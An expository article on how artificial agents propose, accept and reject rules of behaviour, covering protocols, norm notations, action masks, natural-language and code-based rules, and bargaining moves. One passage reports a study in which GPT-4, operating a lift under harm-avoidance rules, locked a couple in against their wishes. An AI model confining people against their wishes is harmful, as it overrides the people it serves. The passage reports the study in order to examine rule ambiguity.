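# How Artificial Agents Propose, Accept and Reject Rules of Behaviour

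## What a bargaining language for rules is

A bargaining language for rules lets artificial agents agree among themselves on how to behave. An agent here is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, usually one its owner gave it. Agents need rules when they share something, such as a road, a warehouse floor or a computer. Research on how they might arrive at such rules belongs to multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence about programs that have to work alongside other people's programs.

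Suppose two agents, A and B, run jobs on one machine. One morning each starts a job that needs more than half of the memory, and both jobs crash. A proposes a rule that B must not start a large job while A has one running. B answers with a counterproposal, which is a new deal offered in place of the one it does not accept. Under B's deal, neither agent may start a large job while the other has one running. A accepts. After these three messages, the agents have a rule that will still apply next month. Accepting the rule does not guarantee compliance, which means acting as an adopted rule requires.

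A designer can build this exchange in three separate layers. The content language is the notation for the rule itself, and here it needs some way to express "large job", "while" and "must not". The speech acts are the messages, and sending one counts as proposing, accepting or rejecting a rule. A's proposal and B's are the same speech act with different content, and B could have put A's exact words in a rejection. The protocol is the public set of rules for who may send which message and when, and for how the exchange ends. Here it allowed B to answer A's proposal with another and made A's acceptance final.

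The separation goes back to the first general languages for communication between agents. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* describes the best known of these, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which dates from the early 1990s. A KQML message requesting the price of IBM shares has an outer part and an inner part. The outer part gives the speech act ("ask-one"), the sender, the receiver and the language of the query, and the inner part is the query itself. KQML software ignores the inner part except to find where it ends, so a designer can replace the content language without changing the speech acts. However, an outer layer that cannot read rules cannot detect when a rule contradicts one already in force, so the agents must check for contradictions themselves.

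Protocols differ in which replies they allow. In the standard "propose" protocol from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2000), one party makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. Under that protocol, B could have rejected A's rule but would have had to start its own exchange to offer the even-handed version. Van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, add two parts that were implicit in the example. Effect rules specify how each message changes the parties' commitments, and outcome rules specify what the dialogue as a whole has decided.

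### Protocol and strategy

The protocol did not require A to open with a rule that bound only B. A's designer may have judged that a greedy first offer leaves more to concede later. That choice is part of A's strategy. An agent's strategy is its way of choosing among the moves that the protocol allows. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess, and the strategy to the way a player decides on the next move.

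The distinction matters because the agents Zlotkin and Rosenschein have in mind come from separate, self-interested designers. These designers may agree on a common protocol, but none can dictate how another's agent will play. They can, however, choose a protocol under which no agent gains by manipulation. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this stability: no agent has an incentive to deviate from the agreed strategy. They also want efficiency, meaning that no other agreement would be better for one agent without being worse for another, along with low demands on computation, no central decision maker and no special roles. These aims can conflict. In one of their settings, each agent must declare how much it values its goal, and may lie. They analyse a strict mechanism and a tolerant one, and find the strict one more stable but less efficient. If A could get the machine more often by exaggerating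 the urgency of its jobs, the two agents on the machine would face the same choice between stability and efficiency.

An outsider also has to be able to check whether agents are following a protocol. Labrou and Finin define the KQML message "tell" partly by what the sender believes, and nobody can inspect the beliefs of a stranger's program. Van Veenen and Prakken therefore let their protocol refer only to what the agents publicly do in the dialogue. This seems the better choice for agents with different owners, since a rule about who may speak is of little use if nobody can tell when an agent has broken it.

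### Rules, norms and sanctions

Much of the literature uses "norm" for both a statement and a habit. This causes a lot of confusion, so it is safer to use two words. A rule is a statement of what some agents must, must not or may do under stated conditions. A norm is a rule that a group shares, either because its members have adopted it or because they follow it in practice. For example, A's first proposal was a rule that never became a norm.

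Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, define the main kinds of rule by way of violation. Let V(n, a) mean that agent a has violated norm n. An action x is then obligatory for a if some norm n has the consequence

¬x → V(n, a),

so that failing to do x counts as a violation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and the condition loses its negation: x → V(n, a). A sanction is a cost attached to breaking a rule, and it needs a second arrow,

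V(n, a) → s,

where s is something that a does not want. In the example, x is starting a large job while the other agent has one running, and s might be the loss of the machine for an hour. Because there are two arrows, agents can agree on what counts as a breach and still quarrel over the penalty.

These definitions assume that an agent can break the rule. The machine's operating system could refuse the second job, and then A and B would need no sanction, but they would also have no decision to make. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat norms as soft constraints because a system has to provide for agents that do not conform, by monitoring behaviour and punishing or rewarding it.

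Permissions fit the scheme badly because they rule nothing out. If B may use the machine at night, nothing B does can violate that permission. Boella and colleagues doubt that a constraint can represent a permission at all, and give the example of the right to use a resource under an access control system. A permission could instead be read as an exception to a wider prohibition. Boella and van der Torre mention this reading but leave bargaining over permissions out of their model.

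Not every norm needs a sanction. Drivers do not care whether everyone keeps left or right, as long as everyone does the same, and a driver who breaks the pattern endangers himself. Boella and van der Torre call such a norm a convention. (The word has a narrower meaning in the theory of social laws, where a convention leaves each agent exactly one permitted strategy.) They contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A norm to cooperate needs a sanction there because each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does.

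Which kind of norm A and B have depends on the machine. If a second large job always crashes both, the newcomer loses by starting it, so their rule is a convention. But suppose the second job only slows the first one down, and the newcomer would be delayed an hour by waiting and half an hour by sharing the memory. It then gains half an hour by breaking the rule, and only a sanction that outweighs this gain and is likely enough to follow removes the incentive.

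### Two senses of emergence

Norm emergence is the process by which a group comes to share a norm without having it imposed from outside. Researchers judge when this has happened in two ways, which count different things.

Most simulations identify norms by counting behaviour. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) found that researchers usually declare a norm to have emerged once a fixed share of the agents choose the same action. In most of the work it cites, the share is 90%. A few studies require 100%, and one counts a norm as soon as it has more followers than any rival. An earlier survey by Savarimuthu and Cranefield had found thresholds as low as 35%. Few studies specify how long the pattern must last, so a population that flips between two habits could pass the test if measured at the right moment. The agents need no concept of a norm, because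 they have only learned which action is rewarded and the observer infers that a norm exists. Morris-Martin and colleagues ask whether one can safely call this a norm.

The other answer is that, where rules are explicit, a norm has emerged when a large enough share of the agents have adopted the stated rule. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), by the same three researchers, argues for this view, though the last stage of its framework looks for agents that have adopted the rule and also comply with it.

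The two counts can give different results. Suppose a hundred agents share the machine instead of two. If 95 of them never overlap because their owners work in different time zones, there is a norm by the behavioural count, even though no agent has stated or accepted a rule. If 95 accept the rule but 40 of those break it every night, there is a norm by the count of adoptions, but it does little to prevent overlap. Bargaining directly affects the count of adoptions, because accepting a rule is one of its moves. Finding its effect on the behavioural count requires an experiment.

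### Designed, drifted and negotiated norms

Agents do not have to bargain over their rules, because a designer can write them in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, study such rules for robots that move along the rows and columns of a grid, as in a warehouse, and must not collide. The first law they consider sends every robot along one fixed circuit through every point of the grid. It prevents all collisions, even among robots that cannot sense one another, but the circuit on a grid of 100 by 100 has 10,000 points, and a robot whose target lies one step behind it must travel 9,999 steps to get there. The second law assumes robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, gives priority at most junctions to the robot that arrived first, and lets the robots take routes close to the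 best ones. Shoham and Tennenholtz also prove that finding a useful law automatically is in general NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Design has two further drawbacks. First, the designer must foresee the conditions under which the agents will work. Morris-Martin and colleagues point out that if these conditions change, someone has to redesign every agent, perhaps while the system ought to keep running. Second, the designer must assume that agents will obey, as Tennenholtz (1998) conceded the theory of social laws had done. An agent with a different designer may find a law irrational and ignore it. If a single agent acts as legislator, rules can change while the system runs, but Boella and van der Torre warn that this makes the agent a target for attack and fraud.

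A group can also drift into a norm by trial and error, as each agent repeats or imitates whatever has worked. This is easy to build because it needs no authority and no agent has to be able to state a rule. But it is slow, and Boella and van der Torre add that the resulting conventions may never form and are hard to change once they do. Drift also doesn't reliably give the whole group one norm. In simulations by Hu and Leung that Morris-Martin and colleagues review, several actions were equally rewarding, and closely knit communities settled on different norms. Drift can also be steered by someone who may not have the group's interest at heart. In other simulations, by Hoffmann, planted agents that kept recommending one rule could replace an established norm when they reached about 30% of the population.

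Bargaining should produce rules that can change while the system runs and that the agents have some reason to keep, because they helped make them. But the agents need a shared language and time to use it, and somebody must devise a protocol that is both fair and efficient. Morris-Martin and colleagues doubt that ordinary participants know enough about the whole system to write good rules, so in their framework participants request a change and specialised agents draft it. They still involve the participants because an agent that keeps running into conflicts while obeying a rule may notice the fault well before an outside observer does. Where one owner controls every agent and the environment is well understood, design still looks better than bargaining. The case for bargaining is strongest when the agents have different owners and their circumstances change.

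Shoham and Tennenholtz objected to having robots negotiate each time two of them are about to collide, because the robots may end up negotiating at every step. Bargaining over a rule is different, because the agents negotiate once for all the collisions that the rule prevents. If settling one collision takes three messages and agreeing on a rule takes sixty, the rule has saved as many messages as it took to agree on after preventing twenty collisions, leaving aside breaches and cases that the rule fits badly.

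For the same reason, bargaining over a rule differs from bargaining over a purchase. Van Veenen and Prakken illustrate their protocol with a car sale in which Paul asks Olga for a brand and a price. He rejects a Peugeot at 10,000 and a Renault at 8,000 with a stereo, then accepts an Audi at 10,000. The deal sets values for a few issues and covers one car. A rule has to state the conditions under which it applies, including conditions that have not yet arisen, and the parties still have to decide what to do about a breach. Paul could also have gone to another dealer. Boella and van der Torre observe that when a few parties negotiate a contract, the choice of partner gives much power to agents with rare abilities. A and B cannot choose their partners, because whoever uses the machine is a party to the problem. But they may not know which of them will have the running job next week, and this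 makes an even-handed rule easier to accept than a division of today's memory. The advantage fades if A already knows that it will have nearly all the large jobs.

### From designed laws to language models

In the 1990s, separate work supplied speech acts (KQML), designed laws (Shoham and Tennenholtz) and protocols for bargaining over joint plans (Zlotkin and Rosenschein). Wooldridge and Parsons's *Logic for Negotiation* examined how hard it is, in logical languages for negotiation, to tell whether the parties have reached agreement, and whether a protocol guarantees that they will. Boella and van der Torre then made norms themselves the subject of negotiation, and *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games* (Boella, Caire and van der Torre, 2008) defined speech acts for this kind of bargaining. Agents built on large language models have since brought in natural language, which *Contemporary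 Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes as the new common means of coordination between agents, far more flexible than the formal languages but open to the misreadings that those languages were meant to prevent. If B answers A's proposal with "fine, but not at night", a KQML message would label the reply as an acceptance or a counterproposal, whereas in plain English A has to guess which it is.

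## How a rule is written so that it can be proposed

An agent can propose only what its content language can express. Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, describe a hospital whose legal department wants to keep patients' information private, while a government agency wants access to it for national security. A compromise might read, "Government officers may read a patient's record only when a case has been presented."

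This sentence can be read as up to three rules. It bans officers from reading a record without a case. Most people would also take it to permit reading once there is a case. The agency's agent may also take it to give the hospital a duty to open the record when an officer asks. Two agents could accept the sentence and find out months later that only one of them had agreed to the duty. Each of the five main notations handles the ban, the permission and the duty differently.

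### Violation rules

In the notation of Boella and van der Torre, where V(n, a) stands for a breach of rule n by agent a, the ban and its sanction become

¬case ∧ read → V(n, officer)

V(n, officer) → suspended

The left side of an arrow is a list of simple facts joined by "and", and the right side is a single fact. A ban on reading or copying therefore needs two arrows. The parties can also reward an officer who keeps the rule by adding an arrow that starts from ¬V(n, officer).

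Agents cannot reach the same rule by starting from a total ban, read → V(n, officer), and adding an exception for officers with a case. In every version of the logic that Boella and van der Torre list, a rule that holds in general also holds under any further condition. The total ban therefore implies read ∧ case → V(n, officer), so an officer with a case who reads is also in breach. The agents have to replace the total ban with a narrower one.

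The permission is missing altogether. When there is a case, no violation follows from the officer's reading, but none follows from a doctor's reading either, and the parties may never have discussed doctors. The notation has no way to mark the difference between an act that they agreed to allow and one that nobody thought about. The duty is easier to write, as a separate rule with the hospital as the possible offender:

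case ∧ request ∧ ¬open → V(m, hospital)

This identifies who broke the rule but not whom the breach wronged, so the agents would have to settle separately who may complain.

### Directed norms

A directed norm names both parties. Aydoğan and colleagues write it as t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent), where the antecedent is the condition and the consequent is the act or result in question. (Despite the name, it is only a statement, and no group need ever share it.) The letter t stands for one of three types. In a commitment, the subject owes it to the object to bring about the consequent when the antecedent holds. In a prohibition, the subject owes it to the object not to. In an authorization, the object entitles the subject to bring it about. The hospital's rule takes two directed norms:

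a(officer, hospital, case, read)

p(officer, hospital, ¬case, read)

The authorization does not contain the ban. In *Nova*, the consequent of an authorization can come about before its antecedent, so an officer who reads a record without any case has satisfied the authorization. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, similarly pair an authorization with a ban for physicians. Those with credentials may operate, and those without may not open patients' records.

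They also define such a set of rules as consistent if it never prohibits an agent from doing something under conditions in which it also authorizes the agent to do it. A program can test this by checking whether the antecedent of the authorization implies the antecedent of the prohibition. "Case" does not imply "no case", so the pair passes. A total ban has the antecedent "true", which everything implies, so combining it with the authorization fails the test. Software can therefore catch a contradictory proposal before anyone accepts it, which the outer layer of a KQML message could not do.

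Each directed norm has a life cycle. It starts as conditional and becomes detached, meaning that it is in force, when its antecedent comes true. It expires if the antecedent can no longer come true, for instance because the deadline for presenting a case has passed. If the antecedent is simply "true", the norm is in force from the start and never expires. A detached norm ends as satisfied or violated, depending on its type:

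| Type | The consequent happens | The consequent never happens | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | satisfied | violated | subject |
| Prohibition | violated | satisfied | subject |
| Authorization | satisfied | violated | object |

If this life cycle is taken literally, the prohibition is in force from the start, because "no case" is true then, and it cannot go back from detached to conditional. An officer who presents a case and then reads the record would therefore still violate it. The parties can avoid this by moving the condition into the consequent, as p(officer, hospital, true, read ∧ ¬case).

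The last row of the table is unusual because the party that granted the right is the one that can break the rule. An officer cannot violate a plain permission, because it forbids nothing. A hospital that mislays the password has not violated it either, because the permission places no duty on the hospital. An authorization is a permission that also obliges whoever grants it to let the other party use it. If an officer presents a case and the hospital's computer still refuses access, the hospital has violated the authorization and is accountable to the officer.

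The formal test is less precise than this idea. Aydoğan and colleagues count an authorization as violated when it is in force and the consequent never occurs, so the hospital would be at fault even if the officer lost interest and never asked for the record. Elsewhere they explain violation more narrowly, as a case in which the officer cannot act. Changing the antecedent to "case ∧ request" would bring the test closer to that explanation.

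What the hospital must do is also open to dispute. *KONT* treats an authorization as a prohibition on the granting party, which must not block the other party. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) treats it as a commitment by the granting party to provide access. If a power failure cut off the officer's access, the hospital would have broken the commitment but arguably not the prohibition.

Directed norms also allow agents to compare proposals. One norm is stronger than another of the same type, between the same parties, if it is in force whenever the other is and satisfying it always satisfies the other. For example, a total ban on reading is stronger than a ban on reading without a case, and an authorization to read with a case or a warrant is stronger than one to read with a case only. Kafalı and colleagues state in *KONT* that widening the consequent makes a prohibition or an authorization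 stronger, whereas a commitment becomes stronger when it promises something more specific.

For authorizations, this last claim doesn't quite follow from the definition. An officer with a right to read or copy a record might copy it without reading it, which would satisfy the wider authorization but not the narrower one. The claim holds if "satisfied" means that the hospital leaves the officer free to do either.

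Some pairs of norms cannot be ranked by strength. For example, a right to read or copy with a case is neither stronger nor weaker than a right only to read with a case or a warrant, because the first permits more actions and the second applies under more conditions. Where two norms can be ranked, an agent can tell whether a new proposal is stronger or weaker than the last one without assigning a number to either, which helps it revise a rule during bargaining. It can also recognise a proposal that would add nothing, because a set of rules that contains a norm already contains every weaker version of it.

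### Limits on actions

A rule can also be a limit on what an agent can do. In the theory of social laws, a law restricts each agent to a smaller set of strategies. The hospital's law would remove every strategy in which an officer reads a record before presenting a case. For learning agents, designers usually turn such a limit into an action mask, a list of the actions available at each step. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) uses masks in a simulation of climate negotiations between regions of the world. If a region agrees to a mitigation rate of at least 20%, the mask removes all lower rates from its choices.

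One mask expresses both the ban and the permission, because the officer can do anything the mask does not remove. Nobody has to watch for breaches, but an officer who urgently needs a record to stop an attack cannot read it first and justify the decision afterwards.

A mask also works only where some system controls the action. Kafalı and colleagues point out in *Desen* that hospital software can refuse to open a record, but cannot stop a physician who has read it from telling someone else. They instead prohibit disclosure, a rule the physician can break but can be held accountable for breaking. Zhang and colleagues face the same problem with climate agreements, because no authority can force states to keep them. They consider fully binding masks less realistic than having regions observe who has kept an agreement and learn to punish those who have not. They also insist that every region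 be able to reject an agreement that would restrict it. Without that right, a mask would be a law imposed by the system's designer rather than an agreement negotiated by the regions.

### Rules in natural language

Agents built on language models can take the sentence as it stands. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, give each rule a short name, some guidance in plain language and a priority. The hospital's rule might be

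*Case before access.* Government officers may read a patient's record only when a case has been presented. Priority 2.

If there is also a priority 1 rule, "give anyone the record they need to prevent a death", an agent that thinks both rules apply follows the priority 1 rule. English can express the duty as easily as the ban, and can include conditions such as "in good faith" that no list of simple facts would capture. But the priorities help only if the agents agree on which rules apply. If the officer thinks a death is likely and the hospital does not, they will follow different rules from the same list.

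Concrete wording seems to help. Kumar and colleagues had six language-model agents gather materials for two building projects in a small grid world, and scored each society on productivity, survival and conflict. No society could score above 0.6, because of how the three measures were weighted and because the simulation eliminated four of the six agents. Societies averaged 0.249 over ten runs under three general rules (be helpful, harmless and honest), and 0.556 under the best set of rules an automatic search found, which told agents among other things to deposit materials immediately. Because the search selected rules for their scores, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to concreteness alone. Ranking the rules was clearly not enough to produce the higher score, since a ranked list of five fairly general rules written by another language model scored 0.332.

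*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the same general rule can lead to opposite actions. The researchers told the language model GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under rules that required it to keep people from harm. A passenger had told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in. Later, under the same rules, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them any longer would do more harm than good.

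Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by how far readers disagree when they apply a rule to particular situations. Each reader answers two questions about a situation: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A reader who answers yes and no scores 1, one who answers no and yes scores 0, and one who gives the same answer twice scores ½. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement is

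d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0 to 1. The ambiguity of the rule is the average of d over all the situations.

Suppose an officer reads a record after presenting a case that a judge has thrown out. If six out of ten readers think the hospital's rule permits this and four think it prohibits it, x̄ is 0.6 and d is 0.96. If a physician reads the record instead, all ten readers may say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits it, because the rule is about officers. Then x̄ is ½ and d is 1, the highest possible value, even though the readers agree completely. Dong and colleagues intend this, since a rule can fail to settle a question without dividing its readers. But it means that a narrow rule will look ambiguous if the test includes many situations outside its scope. Asking about permission and prohibition separately also shows the gap in the violation notation, which does not distinguish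 "permitted" from "not prohibited".

Dong and colleagues cite a finding by Clifford and colleagues (2026) that different systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. Using 5,000 real-world scenarios, He and colleagues found that rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of judges significantly more consistent, and so did telling the judges which method of interpretation to use. For the hospital, the first remedy might replace "presented" with "accepted by a court", and the second might tell the agents to treat anything the rule does not mention as permitted.

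A designer seems to have little reason to tolerate vague rules for the sake of agreement. He and colleagues observe that vague drafting can help a law to pass, because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. But when Dong and colleagues tested this idea on two large public discussions, vaguer statements did not attract broader support. Those discussions were among people, though, and agents negotiating a deal might behave differently.

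### Program code

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, objects to natural-language rules on another ground. Either nobody enforces them, or some program has to translate them into a fixed set of enforceable actions, and it will lose or garble any proposal that its programmer did not foresee. In Rehm's simulated fishery, language-model agents write each law as a function in the programming language Python. The function can change only what an object called World exposes, such as catch limits, penalties, bank accounts and membership of the group. If a hospital's computer had a similar object, the rule might be

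```python
def case_before_access(world):
    for officer in world.officers:
        for patient in world.patients:
            officer.can_read[patient] = patient in officer.cases
```

The last line specifies that a case about one patient doesn't give access to another patient's records, which the English sentence leaves unclear. As written, the function works like an action mask. With a different last line, it could leave the record open and move money from the officer's account to the hospital's whenever the officer read the record without a case. Code can therefore express either a limit or a sanction.

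Before a vote, Rehm's system runs each proposed law on a copy of the world. If the law is faulty, the system returns it to its author with an error message, and the author has up to two attempts to repair it. One check is that money neither appears nor vanishes, so a fine has to go to somebody. Laws that pass the vote run again every round.

When rules are written as code, agents cannot write a rule about anything that the World object leaves out, and the experimenter decides what goes in. A trial run also shows only what the law would do now. If the hospital's law dismissed any officer who read three records without a case, and no officer had yet done so, the trial run would show no dismissals. An agent would have to read the code to find the penalty.

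### Detecting a breach

The notations differ in what a machine needs in order to find a breach, and in what two honest readers can still dispute:

| Notation | Missing from the hospital's rule | How a breach comes to light | What readers can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rules | the permission | a monitor compares events with the left side of each arrow | whether there was a "case" |
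| Directed norms | nothing, if the parties write both norms | a monitor tracks the state of each norm | whether there was a "case", and how much help the hospital owes |
| Limits on actions | any duty to answer for a failure | the system prevents the act | whether the system was right to register a "case" |
| Natural language | nothing | a person or a model has to judge | the wording, and which rule applies |
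| Program code | whatever the World object leaves out | the program checks its own data | whether those data are right |

Formal notation alone does not make breaches visible. In Boella and van der Torre's definition, V(n, a) means that a violation has been recognized, so the sanction depends on somebody noticing. The hospital can log every reading of a record, but it has no log of what officers say afterwards. Breaches by omission are even harder to detect, because no monitor can observe that something will never happen. Without a deadline, the officer could wait for years while the hospital claimed that access was on its way. *Nova* and *Desen* treat failure to act within a set time as an event, which a monitor can record like any other.

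The hospital and the agency would probably do best to bargain over the two directed norms, which establish who is accountable to whom, and let the hospital's software enforce the ban on reading, since that software already controls access.

### Shared vocabulary

Every notation in the table depends on the word "case". Logic can specify how "case" and "read" combine, but not what counts as a case. If the agency's agent counts any open file as a case and the hospital's agent counts only a court order, they can accept the same formula and still disagree about whether the first officer who arrives has a case.

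Aydoğan and colleagues therefore give their agents a shared ontology, which is a formal list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. It contains the names of roles, conditions and values, and agents can use its relations to work out whom a rule covers. If a physician is a kind of hospital staff, for example, a rule for staff also applies to physicians. Each agent also has a private ontology for its preferences about these shared terms, and it does not have to reveal those preferences. One agent may prefer written consent for protecting privacy but verbal consent for patients' safety, because verbal consent is quicker to obtain in an emergency.

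Agents with different owners may have no such list, but they can bargain over the meaning of a term before they bargain over the rule. Burato, Cristani and Viganò (2011), in *Meaning Negotiation as Inference*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about the word "vehicle". Alice's definition allows for six wheels or a tow bar, while Bob's allows at most four wheels and does not mention tow bars. Bob may consider tow bars irrelevant, or he may never have heard of them. Burato and colleagues distinguish both situations from a third, in which the definitions contradict each other. The difference also matters for "case". The hospital's agent can explain what a court order is if the agency's agent has never heard of one, but if the agency's agent left court orders out on purpose, an explanation will not help and one of them has to concede.

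In their model an agent does not need to get its own definition accepted. It accepts a proposed definition φ if φ lies between two that it already finds acceptable, α and β, so that

α → φ → β.

Suppose the hospital's agent would prefer to define a case by a file number, a named patient, a senior officer's signature and a court order (α), but would accept just the file number and the named patient (β). If the agency's agent proposes the file number, the named patient and the signature, the hospital's agent can accept, because everything that meets α also meets the proposal, and everything that meets the proposal also meets β. It would refuse a definition that required only a file number.

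The agents need to share at least a small vocabulary before the first proposal, because they define "case" using "signature" and "senior officer", and they may disagree about those words too.

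## The moves and the order of turns

Agents that share a notation also need rules for the conversation. If agent A proposes a rule and agent B answers with another, A has to know whether its proposal is still open, who speaks next, and whether either of them can end the discussion. Boella and van der Torre settle these points with a protocol of four moves.

### Four moves

They define a negotiation protocol as a tuple of seven parts:

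NP = ⟨Ag, deals, actions, valid, finished, broken, ≥⟩

Ag is the set of negotiating agents, which may represent larger groups. Deals is the set of things they may propose, and which deals belong in it depends on the agents' goals. The sign ≥ stands for a fixed order of the agents, which determines their turns. The actions are:

- propose(a, d), by which agent a puts forward deal d;
- accept(a, d);
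- reject(a, d);
- breakit(a), by which a ends the negotiation without a result.

The other three parts are sets of histories, a history being a finite sequence of actions. A history is finished when all the agents have accepted the last deal. It is broken when the last agent has used breakit instead of making a new proposal. To be valid, a history must meet four conditions:

1. Agents propose or break off only when it is their turn.
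2. After each proposal the other agents accept or reject it, in order, until all have accepted or one has rejected.
3. No agent proposes the same deal twice.
4. The history ends, either finished or broken.

Because of the last condition, only a complete negotiation can be valid. To tell during a negotiation whether anyone has broken the protocol, an observer must check whether the moves so far could still be extended into a valid history.

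In Boella and van der Torre's example, three agents have to divide five tasks. Agent a1 can do tasks 1 to 3, a2 tasks 2 to 4, and a3 tasks 3 to 5. Each would rather do no task, but cares more that the others do theirs. A deal assigns every task to an agent and sets a sanction for each agent. The sanctions are the same in both deals below.

| Move | Action | Tasks for a1 | Tasks for a2 | Tasks for a3 |
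|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | propose(a1, d1) | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | accept(a2, d1) | | | |
| 3 | reject(a3, d1) | | | |
| 4 | propose(a2, d2) | 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | accept(a3, d2) | | | |
| 6 | accept(a1, d2) | | | |

Agent a3 doesn't have to give a reason for rejecting d1, though being assigned three of the five tasks would be a sufficient one. The rejection cancels a2's acceptance, so a2 is free to make a different proposal, and it offers to take over task 3. The turn to propose goes to a2 because it follows a1 in the order, even though a3 objected. The order is circular, so a3 replies to a2 first, then a1.

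An agent makes no separate move to accept its own deal, because proposing a deal already counts as agreeing to it. An agent that opens with a bluff may therefore be bound by it. Replies stop at the first rejection, so if a2 had rejected d1, the others would not have learned whether a3 would accept it.

### Why the bargaining has to end

If there are n agents and k possible deals, and no agent may repeat its own proposal, the agents can make at most n × k proposals. In the example, only a1 can do task 1 and only a3 can do task 5. Two agents can do task 2, three can do task 3 and two can do task 4, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible divisions. With the sanctions fixed, the three agents can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 proposals. Each proposal takes up to three messages, including the replies, so after at most 108 messages the next agent has nothing left to propose and must break off the negotiation.

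An example by Boella and colleagues, about players planning an attack in an online game, seems to assume a stricter rule than the condition as written, namely that nobody may repeat a deal that anyone has already proposed. Only two deals are possible. Agent a proposes one and, if the others reject it, b proposes the other, which everyone accepts because no further proposal is possible. But under the condition as written, c could still propose either deal, and the agents could make six proposals in all.

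This stricter rule would reduce the maximum for the five tasks from 36 proposals to 12. However, it would make the last untried deal an ultimatum, so an agent might hold back its favourite deal until the other agents had used up the alternatives. It would also prevent the group from returning to a deal it had rejected too hastily. The looser rule seems better for bargaining over rules, where agents may need to see several alternatives before they recognise a good one.

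Neither version guarantees that the negotiation will end if the number of possible deals is infinite. When a sanction can be a fine of any size, an agent can propose a fine of 10, then 10.1, then 10.11, and so on. Natural language creates the same problem, because an agent can reword a rejected rule and present it as new. Software could catch many such repeats among directed norms by comparing their strength, but there is no comparable test for rules in plain English. The conditions also set no time limit on moves, so an agent can hold up the negotiation forever by not replying.

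### A veto for every agent

Since a deal needs everyone's acceptance, every agent has a veto. In the example, this protects a3, because a1 and a2 both favoured d1 and a majority vote would have given a3 three tasks against its will.

The veto also protects any agent that does well without a rule. Suppose ten agents share a machine and one always starts its large jobs first. Almost any rule about memory would leave that agent worse off, and it can reject every proposal. It can also use breakit on its turn to propose, which stops the others from discussing the matter further.

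Boella and colleagues add no penalty for breaking off negotiations, on the grounds that all the agents have an interest in reaching agreement. They would add one where agents are negotiating over how to distribute obligations, because some agents may then prefer no agreement. The agent that always starts first also prefers no agreement, so the case for leaving out a penalty looks weak whenever the present situation favours somebody. But a penalty pressures agents to accept a bad rule, which weakens the protection that the veto gave a3.

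A protocol can get around a veto by letting some of the agents agree without the rest. *MOPaC* (2022) proposes a protocol that allows this partial consensus, as an alternative to existing protocols that require every party to agree. Partial consensus suits a joint project that some parties can carry out alone, but it suits a rule about a shared resource less well. If nine agents agree to take turns using a machine's memory, the tenth gets a less crowded machine without taking on any duties.

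### Other sets of moves

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) defines the stacked alternating offers protocol. On its turn, an agent can accept the latest offer, make a counteroffer or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everybody. A counteroffer overrides the previous offer, so there is no separate move for rejecting. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other agents have accepted it one after another.

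Under this protocol, a3 could not simply have rejected d1. It would have had to accept, walk away or make its own offer, such as doing task 5 and leaving tasks 2, 3 and 4 to a2. The agent that objects to a rule therefore gets to draft the next version. This gives a3 more influence than it had under the four-move protocol, but it also means that an objector has to suggest an alternative it prefers.

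The protocol doesn't ban repeated offers, so it usually relies on a deadline to end the negotiation. Aydoğan and colleagues report that agents in a 2015 competition for negotiating programs had three minutes. Repeating an offer under a deadline can be sensible, since an agent that refuses it in the first minute may accept it in the third. NegMAS's *SAOMechanism*, a software implementation of several variants of the protocol, by default allows agents to offer an outcome again just after it has been rejected.

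Aydoğan and colleagues also define a version in which every agent makes an offer before anyone replies. All the agents then accept or reject each offer in turn, and the first offer that they all accept becomes the agreement. No offer replaces another, and the agents learn much more about one another's preferences. For three agents, however, a full round takes three offers and nine replies, compared with three messages in the stacked protocol.

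In one experiment, three agents negotiated under a three-minute deadline in ten scenarios. Each protocol ran 600 times, with every possible order of turns. The stacked protocol did better on social welfare, a measure of how well the group does as a whole. But the agents chose more or less arbitrary offers near a target that fell over time, so they had little use for the additional information. The result may not hold for agents that learn from one another's replies.

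A different set of moves comes from Wooldridge and Parsons, and van Veenen and Prakken build on it. It is for two agents, and consists of request, offer, accept, reject and withdraw. A request is an offer with blanks in it. On the shared machine, A could send

request(limit = ? ∧ hours = night)

to ask what limit on memory B would want at night. Van Veenen and Prakken add the condition that later offers must be consistent with an opening request and cover at least the same issues. B could offer a limit of 60% at night, with a fine for exceeding it, but could not offer a limit for the daytime. The agent that makes the opening request therefore has some control over the agenda.

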